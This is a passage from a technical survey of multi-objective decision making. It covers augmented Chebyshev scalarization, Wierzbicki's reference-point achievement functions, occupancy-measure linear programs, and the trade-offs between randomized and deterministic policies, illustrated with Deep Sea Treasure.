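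When all the weights are positive, every result with the best score is at least weakly Pareto optimal, and at least one of them is Pareto optimal. If only one value vector has the best score, it is Pareto optimal. Qiu and colleagues prove that for policies there is always a set of weights that covers the whole front and for which all the best policies under any one weight have the same value vector. In the two-arm example, any weight on reward 1 below 0.8 works. But again the user would have to know the front to choose such weights.

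Steuer and Choo's 1983 paper offered two repairs. The first, the augmented Chebyshev function, adds a small multiple of the summed shortfalls:

$$g_\rho(\mathbf{V}) = \max_i \, w_i \,(z_i - V_i) + \rho \sum_i (z_i - V_i)$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, the first arm scores 0.18 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.190 and the second scores 0.18 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.185, so the second arm now wins. For any positive $\rho$, improving any objective improves the score, so a dominated result can never win. Geometrically, the sides of the right angle tilt slightly, opening it to a little more than 90 degrees.

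The second repair is lexicographic. It first minimises the ordinary Chebyshev function, then chooses the result with the smallest sum of shortfalls from those that tied for best. The two arms tie at 0.18 in the first stage, and the second stage selects the arm whose shortfalls sum to 0.5 over the one whose shortfalls sum to 1.0. Miettinen reports that this version always returns a Pareto optimal result and can reach all of them, with no $\rho$ to choose. However, it requires a second optimisation.

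### Choosing ρ

The size of $\rho$ limits how lopsided a trade-off the augmented function will accept. With two objectives, suppose $\mathbf{v}$ has the best score and that switching to $\mathbf{u}$ would gain $a$ on objective 1 and lose $b$ on objective 2. The switch raises the largest weighted shortfall by at most $w_2 b$. It also changes the sum of shortfalls by $b - a$. Since $\mathbf{u}$ cannot have a better score than $\mathbf{v}$,

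$$w_2 \, b + \rho\,(b - a) \ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{a}{b} \le 1 + \frac{w_2}{\rho}$$

With $w_2 = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, switching from the selected result to any other gains at most 11 units on objective 1 for each unit lost on objective 2. Geoffrion's definition of proper efficiency requires a limit $M$ of this kind. The limit becomes looser as $\rho$ gets smaller, and with $\rho = 0$ there is no limit.

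The augmented function therefore cannot select an improper point, such as (0, 1) on the curve $y = 1 - x^2$ from the previous section. This is a minor loss, for the reasons given there.

More seriously, a large $\rho$ can also lose ordinary points. Suppose $\rho = 0.04$ in Deep Sea Treasure with the original units. The treasure of 24 is one step nearer than the treasure of 50, which improves the maximum by at most $w$, the weight on time. But its shortfalls add up to 114, compared with 89 for the treasure of 50, and the difference adds 25 × 0.04 = 1 to its score. Since $w$ is below 1 unless treasure has zero weight, the treasure of 50 always beats it. The treasure of 74 is lost as well, because the treasure of 124 is only two steps further and its shortfalls add up to 20 instead of 68. As $\rho$ grows, the sum increasingly outweighs the maximum, and the function behaves more like a weighted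 sum.

With $\rho = 0.001$, all ten treasures can be selected again. Some small enough $\rho$ works for any finite set of results. At the weights from Bowman's proof, a Pareto optimal result beats every other value vector by some margin, and a small enough $\rho$ cannot reverse even the smallest of these margins. *A study of column generation embedded in scalarization methods* describes the augmented method as finding all Pareto optimal solutions, including non-convex ones, which is right for a finite problem if $\rho$ is small enough. Otherwise, Miettinen's warning that the method may miss some solutions applies.

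Making $\rho$ very small also causes problems. With $\rho = 0.001$, the scores of the two tied arms differ by only 0.0005. *Efficient anytime algorithms to solve the bi-objective Next Release Problem* (2024), on choosing features for the next version of a software product, recommends the largest safe $\rho$ because smaller values risk numerical errors in the solver. Its method recalculates $\rho$ for each gap between two known results. A very small $\rho$ is even riskier for a learning agent, because its scores are estimates and their noise can easily hide a difference of 0.0005.

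No single value of the augmentation coefficient suits every problem. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) describes choosing an appropriate value as difficult in general. The 2026 engineering comparison uses 0.001 after rescaling every criterion to the range 0 to 1, but does not test other values. It also multiplies each shortfall in the sum by its weight, which changes the limit on trade-offs. Holzmann and Smith developed an algorithm for finite problems with any number of objectives in *Solving discrete multi-objective optimization problems using modified augmented weighted Tchebychev scalarizations* (2018). It generates the whole front without user guidance, and they believed it was the first general method of this kind to use a variant of the Chebyshev function.

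### Gains that do not compensate

Using the Chebyshev function also means accepting that once one objective has the worst weighted shortfall, no gain on the others can make up for a further loss on it. The augmented version allows compensation, but only through large gains. While objective 1 is the worst, making up for a one-unit loss on it requires a gain of $1 + w_1/\rho$ units on objective 2. With $w_1 = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.01$, that is 91 units.

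Suppose the bandit had another arm, worth (0.79, 0.95). It gives up 0.01 of reward 1 and gains 0.25 of reward 2 compared with the arm worth (0.8, 0.7). Many people would take that trade. Yet with the same weights as before, the new arm scores 0.189 + 0.0026 = 0.1916, which is worse than the other arm's 0.185. Other weights would select the new arm, since it is Pareto optimal, but the user has to realise that the weights need changing.

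This behaviour suits a user who wants balanced results and cares most about the objective furthest behind, but not a user who would trade rewards against each other at a fixed rate.

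## Reference points and achievement functions (from 1979)

The Chebyshev function measures every result from an unattainable utopia point, and the user picks a trade-off by changing the weights. In *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, Andrzej Wierzbicki (1979) proposed that users instead state a reference point, the level they would like for each objective. He argued that any point can serve, attainable or not, and that reference points can replace weights throughout the basic theory. The user then changes the trade-off by moving the reference point.

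Wierzbicki's reasons were partly psychological. He wrote that when he went shopping, he had goals in mind, such as buying milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for his son, rather than preferences between bundles of goods. If he had money left, he might improve on those goals by adding a toy and a gardening tool. He also doubted that a senior decision maker would put up with an analyst who kept asking which of two alternatives she preferred.

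### Satisficing and goal programming

Desired levels were an older idea. Herbert Simon had argued in the 1950s that people seldom maximise anything when they make decisions, and that they instead form aspiration levels and search until they find an option that meets them. This is known as satisficing. Goal programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper proposed in 1961, is similar. The user sets a goal for each objective, and the computer minimises the weighted deviations from the goals.

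Goal programming can return a dominated result. If the goals are attainable, the deviations can fall to zero, and the search can then stop even if a better result exists. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, show that this can happen even when a goal is out of reach. Their example has two costs to minimise, with goals of 0 and 3. The Pareto optimal results lie on the line from (1, 2) to (2, 1). Goal programming can return (1, 3), which misses the first goal by 1 and meets the second exactly. The result (1, 2) has the same first cost and a lower second cost, but goal programming rates the two results equally because it ignores any reduction below a goal.

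Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, illustrated what he wanted instead with a boss who sets the levels and a staff who work out the plans. If the levels are out of reach, the staff get as close as they can. If the levels are only just attainable, the staff deliver exactly what the boss asked for. If the staff can do better on every objective, they do so without being told. Simon's satisficers would stop once they had met the levels. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, called his own version quasi-satisficing.

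### Why a distance will not do

Suppose a user of Deep Sea Treasure asks for 40 units of treasure within 15 steps, so the reference point $\mathbf{r}$ is (−15, 40). The submarine can beat this by collecting the treasure of 50 in 14 steps. It could also bump into a wall on the way and take 15. With a weight of 1 on time and 0.05 on treasure, compare the Chebyshev distance from the reference point, which we minimise, with Wierzbicki's kind of score, which we maximise:

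$$d(\mathbf{v}) = \max_j \, w_j \,|v_j - r_j| \qquad s(\mathbf{v}) = \min_j \, w_j \,(v_j - r_j)$$

| Result | Weighted time surplus | Weighted treasure surplus | Distance $d$ | Achievement $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−14, 50) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | **0.5** |
| (−15, 50) | 0 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0 |

Wasting a step gives a smaller distance because arriving early counts as a deviation. No attainable result is closer to the reference point than (−15, 50), so an agent that minimised the distance perfectly would learn to waste a step. The achievement function keeps the sign of each difference, so a surplus counts as a gain and the direct route scores better.

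This problem does not arise with a utopia point. Every result falls short of it on every objective, so the distance and the achievement function differ only in sign and give the same ranking. Milan Zeleny relied on this and used only goals well beyond anything attainable. Wierzbicki objected that goal-setting loses its main attraction if users can only set unrealistic goals.

The best attainable score also shows whether the user asked for too much. With the same weights, three different requests lead to the treasure of 50:

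| Reference point | Best result | Best score | Status of the reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−15, 40) | (−14, 50) | 0.5 | attainable with room to spare |
| (−14, 50) | (−14, 50) | 0 | only just attainable |
| (−13, 60) | (−14, 50) | −1 | out of reach |

The middle row illustrates a general property. If the reference point is set at a Pareto optimal value vector $\mathbf{v}$, then $\mathbf{v}$ scores 0. Another value vector can score 0 or more only if it is at least as good as $\mathbf{v}$ on every objective, which is impossible because nothing dominates $\mathbf{v}$. So $\mathbf{v}$ has the highest score, whatever the shape of the front and whatever the positive weights. This argument moves the reference point and keeps the weights fixed, whereas Bowman's proof for the Chebyshev function kept the utopia point fixed and chose weights to suit each result.

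Like the Chebyshev function, the minimum can give a route with wasted steps the same score as the direct one. The augmented achievement function breaks such ties in the same way, by adding a small multiple of the summed surpluses:

$$s_\rho(\mathbf{v}) = \min_j \, w_j\,(v_j - r_j) + \rho \sum_j (v_j - r_j)$$

Wierzbicki gives this formula, with all weights equal to 1, as the prototype of his class of functions. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the utopia point, the formula is the augmented Chebyshev function with the sign reversed, and $\rho$ has the same role in both.

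### Conditions on an achievement function

Many other formulas would also work, so Wierzbicki defined the class by conditions on how the score behaves. Two of them concern improvements:

- A function is **strictly increasing** if the score rises whenever a result improves on every objective. A result with the best score is then at least weakly Pareto optimal.
- A function is **strongly increasing** if the score rises whenever one result dominates another. A result with the best score is then Pareto optimal, because anything that dominated it would score higher.

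(Wierzbicki's own terms were strictly and strongly "order-preserving".) Ordinary utility functions can meet these conditions too. What makes a function an achievement function is its relation to the reference point:

- A function is **order-representing** if its score is zero or more exactly when a result is at or above the reference point on every objective.
- A function is **order-approximating** if its score is zero or more for all of those results, and otherwise only for results in a thin margin around them. In the margin, a large surplus on one objective makes up for a small shortfall on another.

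The plain minimum is strictly increasing and order-representing, while the augmented function is strongly increasing but only order-approximating. For example, with weights of 1 and 0.05 and $\rho = 0.01$, a result that takes one step too many still scores zero under the augmented function if it brings 101 more units of treasure than the user asked for, because −1 + 0.01 × (101 − 1) = 0.

It would be better to have a function that is both strongly increasing and order-representing. Wierzbicki wrote that it was easy to show this is impossible, but did not include a proof. There is a short one for continuous functions. Take two objectives and the point $\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{r} + (1, 0)$, which dominates the reference point. If $s$ has both properties, then

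$$s(\mathbf{u}) > s(\mathbf{r}) \ge 0$$

Lowering the second objective by a small amount $\delta$ gives the point $\mathbf{r} + (1, -\delta)$, which is below the reference point on that objective, so its score must be negative. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, these points approach $\mathbf{u}$ while their scores stay negative, so by continuity $s(\mathbf{u})$ cannot be positive, which is a contradiction. The same argument works with more objectives.

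The proof needs continuity, because a function with a jump can have both properties. One example scores a result by its total surplus $\sum_j (v_j - r_j)$ if the result is at or above the reference point, and by $-e^{-\sum_j (v_j - r_j)}$ otherwise. With such a function, a tiny error in estimating a result near the boundary can change its score greatly, which is a serious drawback for a learning agent, whose value vectors are estimates.

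A continuous function must therefore give up one of the two properties. The plain minimum reliably shows whether the reference point is attainable, but may return a result with a wasted step. The augmented function never returns a dominated result, but its best score can be positive even when the reference point is unattainable. For example, no route brings 75 units of treasure within 18 steps. With (−18, 75) as the reference point and $\rho = 0.01$, the best score is −0.05, which is correctly negative. With $\rho = 0.03$, the treasure of 124 scores −1 + 0.03 × 48 = 0.44, so the reference point looks attainable.

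Wierzbicki used a different function in 1979, which also lets the user make the margin thinner. Written for objectives that we maximise, it is

$$s(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_j (v_j - r_j)^2 - c \sum_j \max(0,\; r_j - v_j)^2 \qquad (c > 1)$$

A surplus of $a$ adds $a^2$ to the score, while a shortfall of $b$ subtracts $(c-1)b^2$. The function is strongly increasing, and a surplus can make up for a shortfall only if $b \le a/\sqrt{c-1}$. With $c = 101$, the shortfall can be at most a tenth of the surplus. However, squaring gives uneven surpluses a higher score, so surpluses of 2 and 0 score 4 while surpluses of 1 and 1 score 2. Scoring by the minimum would rank the even pair higher.

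### Steering by moving the reference point

In Wierzbicki's procedure, the computer first optimises each objective separately and shows the user the best and worst values that each objective takes in these runs. The user then names the levels she wants. The computer returns the result with the best achievement score, and she accepts it or changes the levels.

Suppose she asks for 60 units of treasure within 13 steps and gets 50 in 14, as before. Wanting more treasure, she then asks for 100 within 17 steps and, with $\rho = 0.01$, gets 74 in 17. She might stop there without knowing that two more steps would bring 124. To guard against this, Wierzbicki's procedure also tries extra reference points, raising each desired level in turn by the distance between the request and the answer. Here that distance is 26, so one extra reference point is (−17, 126), which leads to the treasure of 124. The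 extra answers are usually spread widely if the request is far from the front, and narrow to the immediate alternatives as it gets close.

Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980), in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, built this loop into SESAME, an interactive optimisation system for IBM mainframes. Their programs handled linear problems with up to 99 objectives and 1,000 to 2,000 constraints. They first solved the problem with a reference point of all zeros, then gradually moved the reference point to the levels the user had chosen, updating the solution as it moved. An optional program forced the sequence of answers to converge. The software left out the small extra term, so it guaranteed only weak Pareto optimality.

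Kallio and colleagues tested the approach on a forest-sector model with twenty criteria, two for each of ten time periods. They found it "generally very satisfactory" and attributed this partly to its simplicity, though they were judging their own software.

Kallio and colleagues also proposed learning from the user's moves, though they had not yet implemented this. If she prefers her new request to the last answer, the difference between the two points is a direction she likes. The computer can then keep only the results that are optimal under some weighted sum consistent with these directions. If her statements conflict, it drops the oldest ones first. The method suits linear problems, whose fronts are convex, but in Deep Sea Treasure it would rule out eight of the ten treasures before the user had stated any preference.

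In later versions, the user sets two levels for each objective, an aspiration level that she would like to reach and a reservation level that she needs to reach if at all possible. The computer converts each objective to a common scale with 0 at the reservation level and 1 at the aspiration level, then maximises the lowest converted value plus a small multiple of the sum of all the converted values.

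For example, suppose the user would like to take 10 steps but can accept 18, and would like 60 units of treasure but can accept 20. The treasure of 50 scores (18 − 14)/8 = 0.5 for time and (50 − 20)/40 = 0.75 for treasure, so its lowest value is 0.5. The treasure of 24 scores 0.1 for treasure, and the treasure of 74 scores 0.125 for time. The treasures of 16 and 124 each miss a reservation level. The treasure of 50 is chosen because its lowest value is the highest, and the user doesn't have to choose a weight.

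The scale is steeper below the reservation level and usually flatter above the aspiration level than between them. This penalises unacceptable results heavily and gives only a small bonus for exceeding an aspiration. Ogryczak and Lahoda prove that a two-stage version, which maximises the lowest value first and uses the sum only to break ties, always returns a Pareto optimal result. The result meets every reservation level if any attainable result does, and the same holds for the aspiration levels. They also show that goal programming software can do all this if it accepts negative weights on deviations in the good direction, so that exceeding a goal improves the score.

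### Where the levels and scales come from

Users may not know what to ask for, but Wierzbicki argued that the first request does not have to be right, since the user learns from each answer. This does not guarantee that she will stop at her favourite result. Wierzbicki proved in 1979 that, on a convex problem and with limits on how the user may move the reference point, the requests and answers converge to each other. He did not prove that they converge to her favourite result, and thought that studying this would "only confuse the issue", because the aim was a compromise in terms of goals rather than utility. A year later, he wrote that the user could reach her favourite result if she moved the levels sensibly enough.

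Scaling is a harder problem, because a function that takes the smallest of several surpluses has to compare steps with treasure. With a reference point of (−13, 60), weights of 1 and 0.05 select the treasure of 50, but equal weights select the treasure of 74. Wierzbicki accepted that users need reasonable scales, but said it was a mistake to equate choosing scales with choosing weights, since any measurement requires a scale.

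He was right that scales matter less here than weights do in a weighted sum. With the plain minimum, the scales do not affect whether the best score is positive or negative, and a user who asks for a particular Pareto optimal result gets it at any scale. But the scales do affect the result of every other request, and a user who doesn't know the front will mostly make those. *Incorporating preference information in interactive reference point methods for multiobjective optimization* (2009) introduced ways to use more of what the user says when turning her reference point into a result. Aspiration and reservation levels also help, because the gap between them sets the scale, but the user has to supply twice as many numbers.

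It may be easier to ask her to rank a few examples. In *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression*, Barbati and Greco (2026) infer both the weights and the reference point from such a ranking. Their program searches for parameters that give preferred options higher scores. If no parameters reproduce the ranking exactly, it chooses those that need the smallest total correction to the scores.

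They illustrate the method with a choice among ten items on a limited budget, with three criteria. There are 584 affordable selections, of which 14 are Pareto optimal. A simulated user with a known utility function ranked four of the 14, and the fitted function reproduced the ranking without error. After further steps to balance the weights and adjust the reference point, the program suggested a new selection, which was the simulated user's favourite of all 584.

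This is encouraging, but it is one small example with a perfectly consistent user, and four ranked options only loosely constrain the parameters. Barbati and Greco report several sets of weights that fit the ranking perfectly, with the weight on the first criterion ranging from 0.24 to 0.75. A plain weighted sum also fits. Weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 give the four options scores of 21.8, 21.4, 19.8 and 19.4, which matches the user's ranking. The ranking is therefore no evidence that this user has a reference point.

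More rankings would narrow the range of possible weights but could never fully determine the reference point. With weights of 1 and 0.05, moving the reference point in Deep Sea Treasure from (−15, 40) to (−13, 80) lowers every result's minimum by 2, so the ranking stays the same. Yet the submarine can easily meet the first request and cannot meet the second. Barbati and Greco therefore treat the inferred point as one representative of a family of equivalent points. The function can still guide a search, but the sign of its score no longer shows whether the user will be satisfied. The method also needs comparable scales, so Barbati and Greco recommend normalising criteria that have different units or very different ranges.

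## Randomized policies and the shape of the front (from 2010)

The front of the original Deep Sea Treasure has a dent only if the submarine must go to the same treasure on every trip. Suppose it may choose by chance, going to the farthest treasure with probability 4/9 and to the nearest with probability 5/9. Its average results are

$$\text{time: } \tfrac{4}{9}(-19) + \tfrac{5}{9}(-1) = -9 \qquad \text{treasure: } \tfrac{4}{9}(124) + \tfrac{5}{9}(1) \approx 55.7$$

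This value vector dominates (−9, 16), the result of always fetching the treasure of 16. Mixtures of the same two trips also dominate the other seven treasures that weighted sums miss. To average $t$ steps, the submarine makes the longer trip with probability $(t-1)/18$, and its average treasure then lies on the straight line between the two end points. At an average of 14 steps, the mixture collects 89.8 on average, while always fetching the treasure 14 steps away collects 50.

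If randomized policies are allowed, the Pareto front is therefore the line segment from (−1, 1) to (−19, 124), which is convex. But a policy that averages 55.7 units of treasure still brings back either 1 or 124 on each trip, so a user who cares about single trips may prefer a treasure on the concave part of the deterministic front.

### Counting visits

The same thing happens in every problem with finitely many states and actions, and the usual proof counts how often the agent takes each action in each state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets it out in full. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

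$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The value of the policy on objective $i$ is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the expected immediate reward $R_i(s,a)$:

$$V_i = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, R_i(s,a)$$

The counts cannot take arbitrary values, because an agent can only leave a state as often as it gets there. If $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$, then

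$$\sum_a x(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\, x(s,a)$$

Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy this equation for every state are the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. The policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a) / \sum_b x(s,b)$. If the agent never visits $s$, the policy can take any action there.

For example, suppose half of the submarine's trips should end at the nearest treasure, a quarter at the treasure worth 50 and a quarter at the farthest. The routes to the last two can share their first seven moves to the right. In the cell where they separate, moving down and moving right each have an occupancy of 1/4, for a total of 1/2. The submarine should therefore move down there with probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2.

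The constraints on $x$ are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic stationary policy. Since value vectors are a linear function of $x$, they also form a convex polytope, the smallest convex region that contains the value vectors of all deterministic stationary policies. Policies with memory do not enlarge this region, because their occupancy measures satisfy the same constraints. For any such policy, some stationary randomized policy therefore has the same value vector.

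Averaging the occupancies of two policies averages their values, but averaging their action probabilities state by state generally does not. This is because the value of a policy that randomizes in two successive states contains the product of the two probabilities.

Qiu and colleagues prove the polytope result for fixed-length episodes in their Proposition 4.1. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) also matches Pareto optimal policies to the solutions of a multi-objective linear program, and uses this match to list all deterministic Pareto optimal policies.

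The result concerns average returns, so it applies only under SER. Under ESR, a mixture's score is the average of its parts' scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The result also requires all objectives to share the same transition probabilities. Designers who do not know which of several possible environments is the real one sometimes treat the return in each as a separate objective. Grand-Clément gives an example of this kind in which the value vectors of stationary policies do not form a convex set, and policies with memory reach results that no stationary policy can.

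### A linear program for the Chebyshev function

If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, occupancy measures make the augmented Chebyshev function easy to optimise. Perny and Weng (2010), in *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, combined them with the standard trick of replacing the maximum by an extra variable $\alpha$. Writing $V_i$ for the sum of rewards given above, the program is

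$$\begin{aligned} \min_{x,\,\alpha} \quad & \alpha + \rho \sum_i w_i\,(z_i - V_i) \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \alpha \ge w_i\,(z_i - V_i) \quad \text{for every objective } i \\ & \sum_a x(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s' \\ & x(s,a) \ge 0 \end{aligned}$$

The problem is linear, so ordinary linear programming software can solve it, and the policy can be computed from $x$. Perny and Weng set $\mathbf{z}$ to the ideal point, which they find by optimising each objective separately. To scale each objective, they estimate its nadir as the worst value among the resulting policies, then divide the user's weight by the distance between that estimate and the ideal value.

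In Deep Sea Treasure, the scales are 18 steps and 123 units of treasure. If the submarine goes to the farthest treasure with probability $p$ and the nearest otherwise, its scaled shortfall is $p$ on time and $1-p$ on treasure. With equal weights and a negligible $\rho$, the best choice is $p = 1/2$, which averages (−10, 62.5) and scores 0.5. The best deterministic policy fetches the treasure of 50 and scores 0.72, with shortfalls of 13/18 on time and 74/123 on treasure. Under ESR, the deterministic policy is better than the mixture, which scores 1 because every trip to either end has a shortfall of 1 on one objective.

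The solution usually randomizes between actions, but only in a few states. A linear program with an optimal solution has one at a corner, where there are no more non-zero variables than constraints. This program has one constraint per state and one per objective. The variable $\alpha$ is non-zero unless every shortfall is zero, and every visited state has at least one non-zero variable. With $n$ objectives, that leaves room for $n-1$ additional actions across all states. So with two objectives, the agent never needs to randomize in more than one state. The submarine can randomize in the starting cell between moving down to the nearest treasure and moving right towards the farthest, then follow a fixed route.

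### Why the starting state matters

With a single reward, one policy is optimal from every starting state, but under the Chebyshev function the optimal policy can depend on where the agent starts, even when $\mathbf{z}$ is recalculated for each starting state.

In a state C, the agent chooses between rewards of (4, 0) and (0, 4), and then the episode ends. If the agent starts in C, the ideal point is (4, 4). With equal weights and no scaling, the best compromise is to choose each action half the time, for an average reward of (2, 2).

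Now suppose the agent starts one step earlier, in a state B where it chooses between (10, 0) and (0, 2), and both actions lead to C. Ignoring discounting, the ideal point is (14, 6). The best policy takes (10, 0) in B, then chooses (4, 0) in C with probability 1/4. It averages (11, 3), which is 3 short of the ideal point on each objective. If the agent still chose each action in C half of the time, it would average (12, 2) and fall 4 short on the second objective.

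So the right behaviour in C depends on where the episode began. A weighted sum would favour the same action in C from either start, because the rewards collected in B only add a constant to the score. Perny and Weng therefore fix a starting state, or a distribution over starting states if the start is uncertain, before solving the program. Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2013), in *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, report that their version also depends on the starting state and violates the Bellman principle, on which Q-learning relies. They also use linear programming, and demonstrate it on navigation and inventory management.

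Perny and Weng tested their program on a robot moving around a grid, whose moves sometimes went astray. For 100 instances, they drew the rewards at random so that each action was good on one objective and poor on the other. The weighted sum usually gave lopsided results, while the Chebyshev solutions were always balanced. In a second set of instances, each action in the starting state earned a large bonus on one randomly chosen objective, which left every deterministic policy lopsided. The Chebyshev solutions were still balanced because randomized policies were allowed. These tests show that a user who wants balance cannot rely on a weighted sum, but since the program was designed to produce balanced solutions, they do not show that balance is the right goal.

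### The case for weighted sums

The 2008 argument against weighted sums is much weaker if the region of value vectors is convex. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) showed in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that weighted sums can find every Pareto optimal policy once the agent may randomize. Qiu and colleagues showed more exactly, in Proposition 4.2, that a randomized policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum with positive weights.

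Positive weights are enough to find every Pareto-optimal point of a polytope, because a polytope has finitely many flat sides and the ratios of gain to loss are therefore bounded. Convexity alone does not guarantee this. For example, the point (0, 1) on the curve $y = 1 - x^2$ is optimal only when the weight on $x$ is zero.

This is a strong argument for weighted sums, which are much easier to optimise. If randomized policies are acceptable and only averages matter, a designer can reach any trade-off on the front with standard single-reward algorithms. There must then be some reason other than coverage to use the Chebyshev function.

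### Choosing a point on a flat face

Chebyshev scalarization offers control over ties on flat parts of the front, and Qiu and colleagues criticize weighted sums for these ties. The problem concerns randomized policies, as the discussion after their Proposition 4.8 makes clear, although their list of contributions attributes it to deterministic ones. It affects every trade-off that is not a corner, because the front of a polytope consists entirely of corners and flat parts, but the paper presents it as occurring in certain situations.

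Deep Sea Treasure is the extreme case, because its randomized front is a single straight line. With a weight of 18/141 on treasure, every mixture of the nearest and farthest trips ties for best. With any other weight, only one of those two trips is best. The coverage theorem holds here, but a user who adjusts the weight will only see the submarine switch between the two trips.

Changing the Chebyshev weights moves the optimal mixture gradually. The mixture worth (−9, 55.7) falls short of the utopia point (0, 125) by 9 and 69.3, so the construction in Bowman's proof gives weights of 0.885 on time and 0.115 on treasure. No other mixture scores as well under these weights, because visiting the distant treasure more often takes longer and visiting it less often brings less treasure. Raising the time weight to 0.9 shifts the optimum to an average of 8.3 steps and 50.6 units of treasure.

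Propositions 4.7 and 4.8 extend Bowman's coverage result to policies and guarantee this control in general. With suitably chosen weights, only one value vector is optimal, so finding any optimal policy is enough.

The objection is weaker if the user has already found the corners. Someone who knows the two end points of Deep Sea Treasure can average 9 steps by taking the long trip with probability 4/9, with no further optimisation. With two objectives, straight lines between neighbouring corners form the whole front, so any point on it is a mixture of at most two deterministic policies.

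This gets harder with three objectives, as Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, explain. The corners alone do not show directly which of them share a face, or which faces belong to the front. Li and colleagues prove that two neighbouring corners almost always belong to deterministic policies that differ in a single state, provided the agent has some chance of starting in each state. This gives a way to walk across the front:

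1. Find one Pareto optimal deterministic policy by maximising a weighted sum with positive weights.
2. Evaluate every policy that differs from it in one state, and discard the dominated ones.
3. Build the smallest convex region that contains the remaining value vectors and the current one, and find the faces that meet at the current corner.
4. Keep the faces that some set of positive weights would select, and repeat from step 2 at each new corner on them.

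With 100 states and five actions, a policy has only 400 such neighbours, compared with $5^{100}$ deterministic policies in total. But the walk takes one round per corner of the front and needs a known model, so it suits a user who wants to see the whole front. The Chebyshev program also needs the model, but it finds one trade-off directly, which is enough for a user who wants a single policy.

### When chance is unwelcome

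All this assumes that the user will accept a randomized policy, and many users will not. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) lists safety, accountability and interpretability as common reasons to prefer deterministic policies. In a safety-critical setting, a policy that performs well on average may still occasionally do something catastrophic. Grand-Clément points out that randomizing leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners in a field such as healthcare. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) adds that random behaviour is hard to reproduce and therefore to debug. It also mentions product design, where every copy of a product should have the same design.

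Another reason is that a user may care about the outcome of a single run, as does the user whose submarine has air for 15 steps. The mixture that averages 14 steps also averages 89.8 units of treasure, far more than the treasure of 50. But it sends the submarine on the 19-step trip with probability 13/18, so about 72% of trips run out of air. For this user, the mixture does not dominate the treasure of 50 in any useful sense.

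If the task repeats and only the long-run average matters, a fixed schedule can replace a coin toss. A company that sends its submarine far on four of every nine trips gets the average of (−9, 55.7) without randomness.

Memory can do the same within an episode. Suppose a driver chooses every day between a fast route worth (1, 0) and a cheap one worth (0, 1), with $\gamma = 0.5$. There is only one state, so a deterministic stationary policy must always repeat the same choice and is worth (2, 0) or (0, 2). Choosing by a fair coin toss each day is worth (1, 1) in expectation. A driver who remembers whether it is the first day can take the fast route once and the cheap route every day after that. This earns 1 on the first objective and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 on the second, which matches the coin toss.

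Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which the two objectives are the probabilities of reaching two kinds of goal. Deterministic stationary policies achieve (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). A deterministic policy that takes one action on its first visit to a certain state and another on later visits achieves (1, 0.8), which dominates (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7). They note that fully replacing randomness may require an arbitrarily large memory.

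In Deep Sea Treasure, giving a deterministic policy memory within an episode does not help. The moves have no random element, so the policy still follows the same route every time and ends at one of the ten treasures. The front therefore keeps its dent, and the original reason for using a Chebyshev function still applies.

### The cost of ruling out chance

Deterministic policies are simpler to carry out but much harder to optimise. Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether a deterministic stationary policy can achieve given levels of the objectives is NP-complete, even with two objectives. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If the agent may use randomness and memory, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for a fixed number of objectives.

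The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For the list 3, 5, 8, 9, which sums to 25, and a target of 14, the decision process moves from the start to one of four states with probabilities 3/25, 5/25, 8/25 and 9/25. In each state, the agent chooses goal 1 or goal 2. Suppose it must reach goal 1 with probability at least 14/25 and goal 2 with probability at least 11/25. These probabilities add up to 1, so without randomizing, the agent must choose goal 1 in states whose numbers sum to exactly 14. Here 5 and 9 work, but in a long list the right subset can be very hard to find. An agent that may randomize can avoid this search by choosing goal 1 with probability 14/25 in every state.

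The number of trade-offs can also grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013) describe a chain of $N$ decisions in which the deterministic policies have $2^N$ different value vectors, all Pareto optimal. With 20 decisions, there are 1,048,576 trade-offs. They all lie on one straight line, so a user who accepts randomness can get any of them by mixing the policies at the two ends of the line.

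Perny and colleagues also give constraints that exclude randomness from a linear program like the one above. Each action in each state gets a switch $d(s,a)$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) \le 1 \qquad (1-\gamma)\,x(s,a) \le d(s,a)$$

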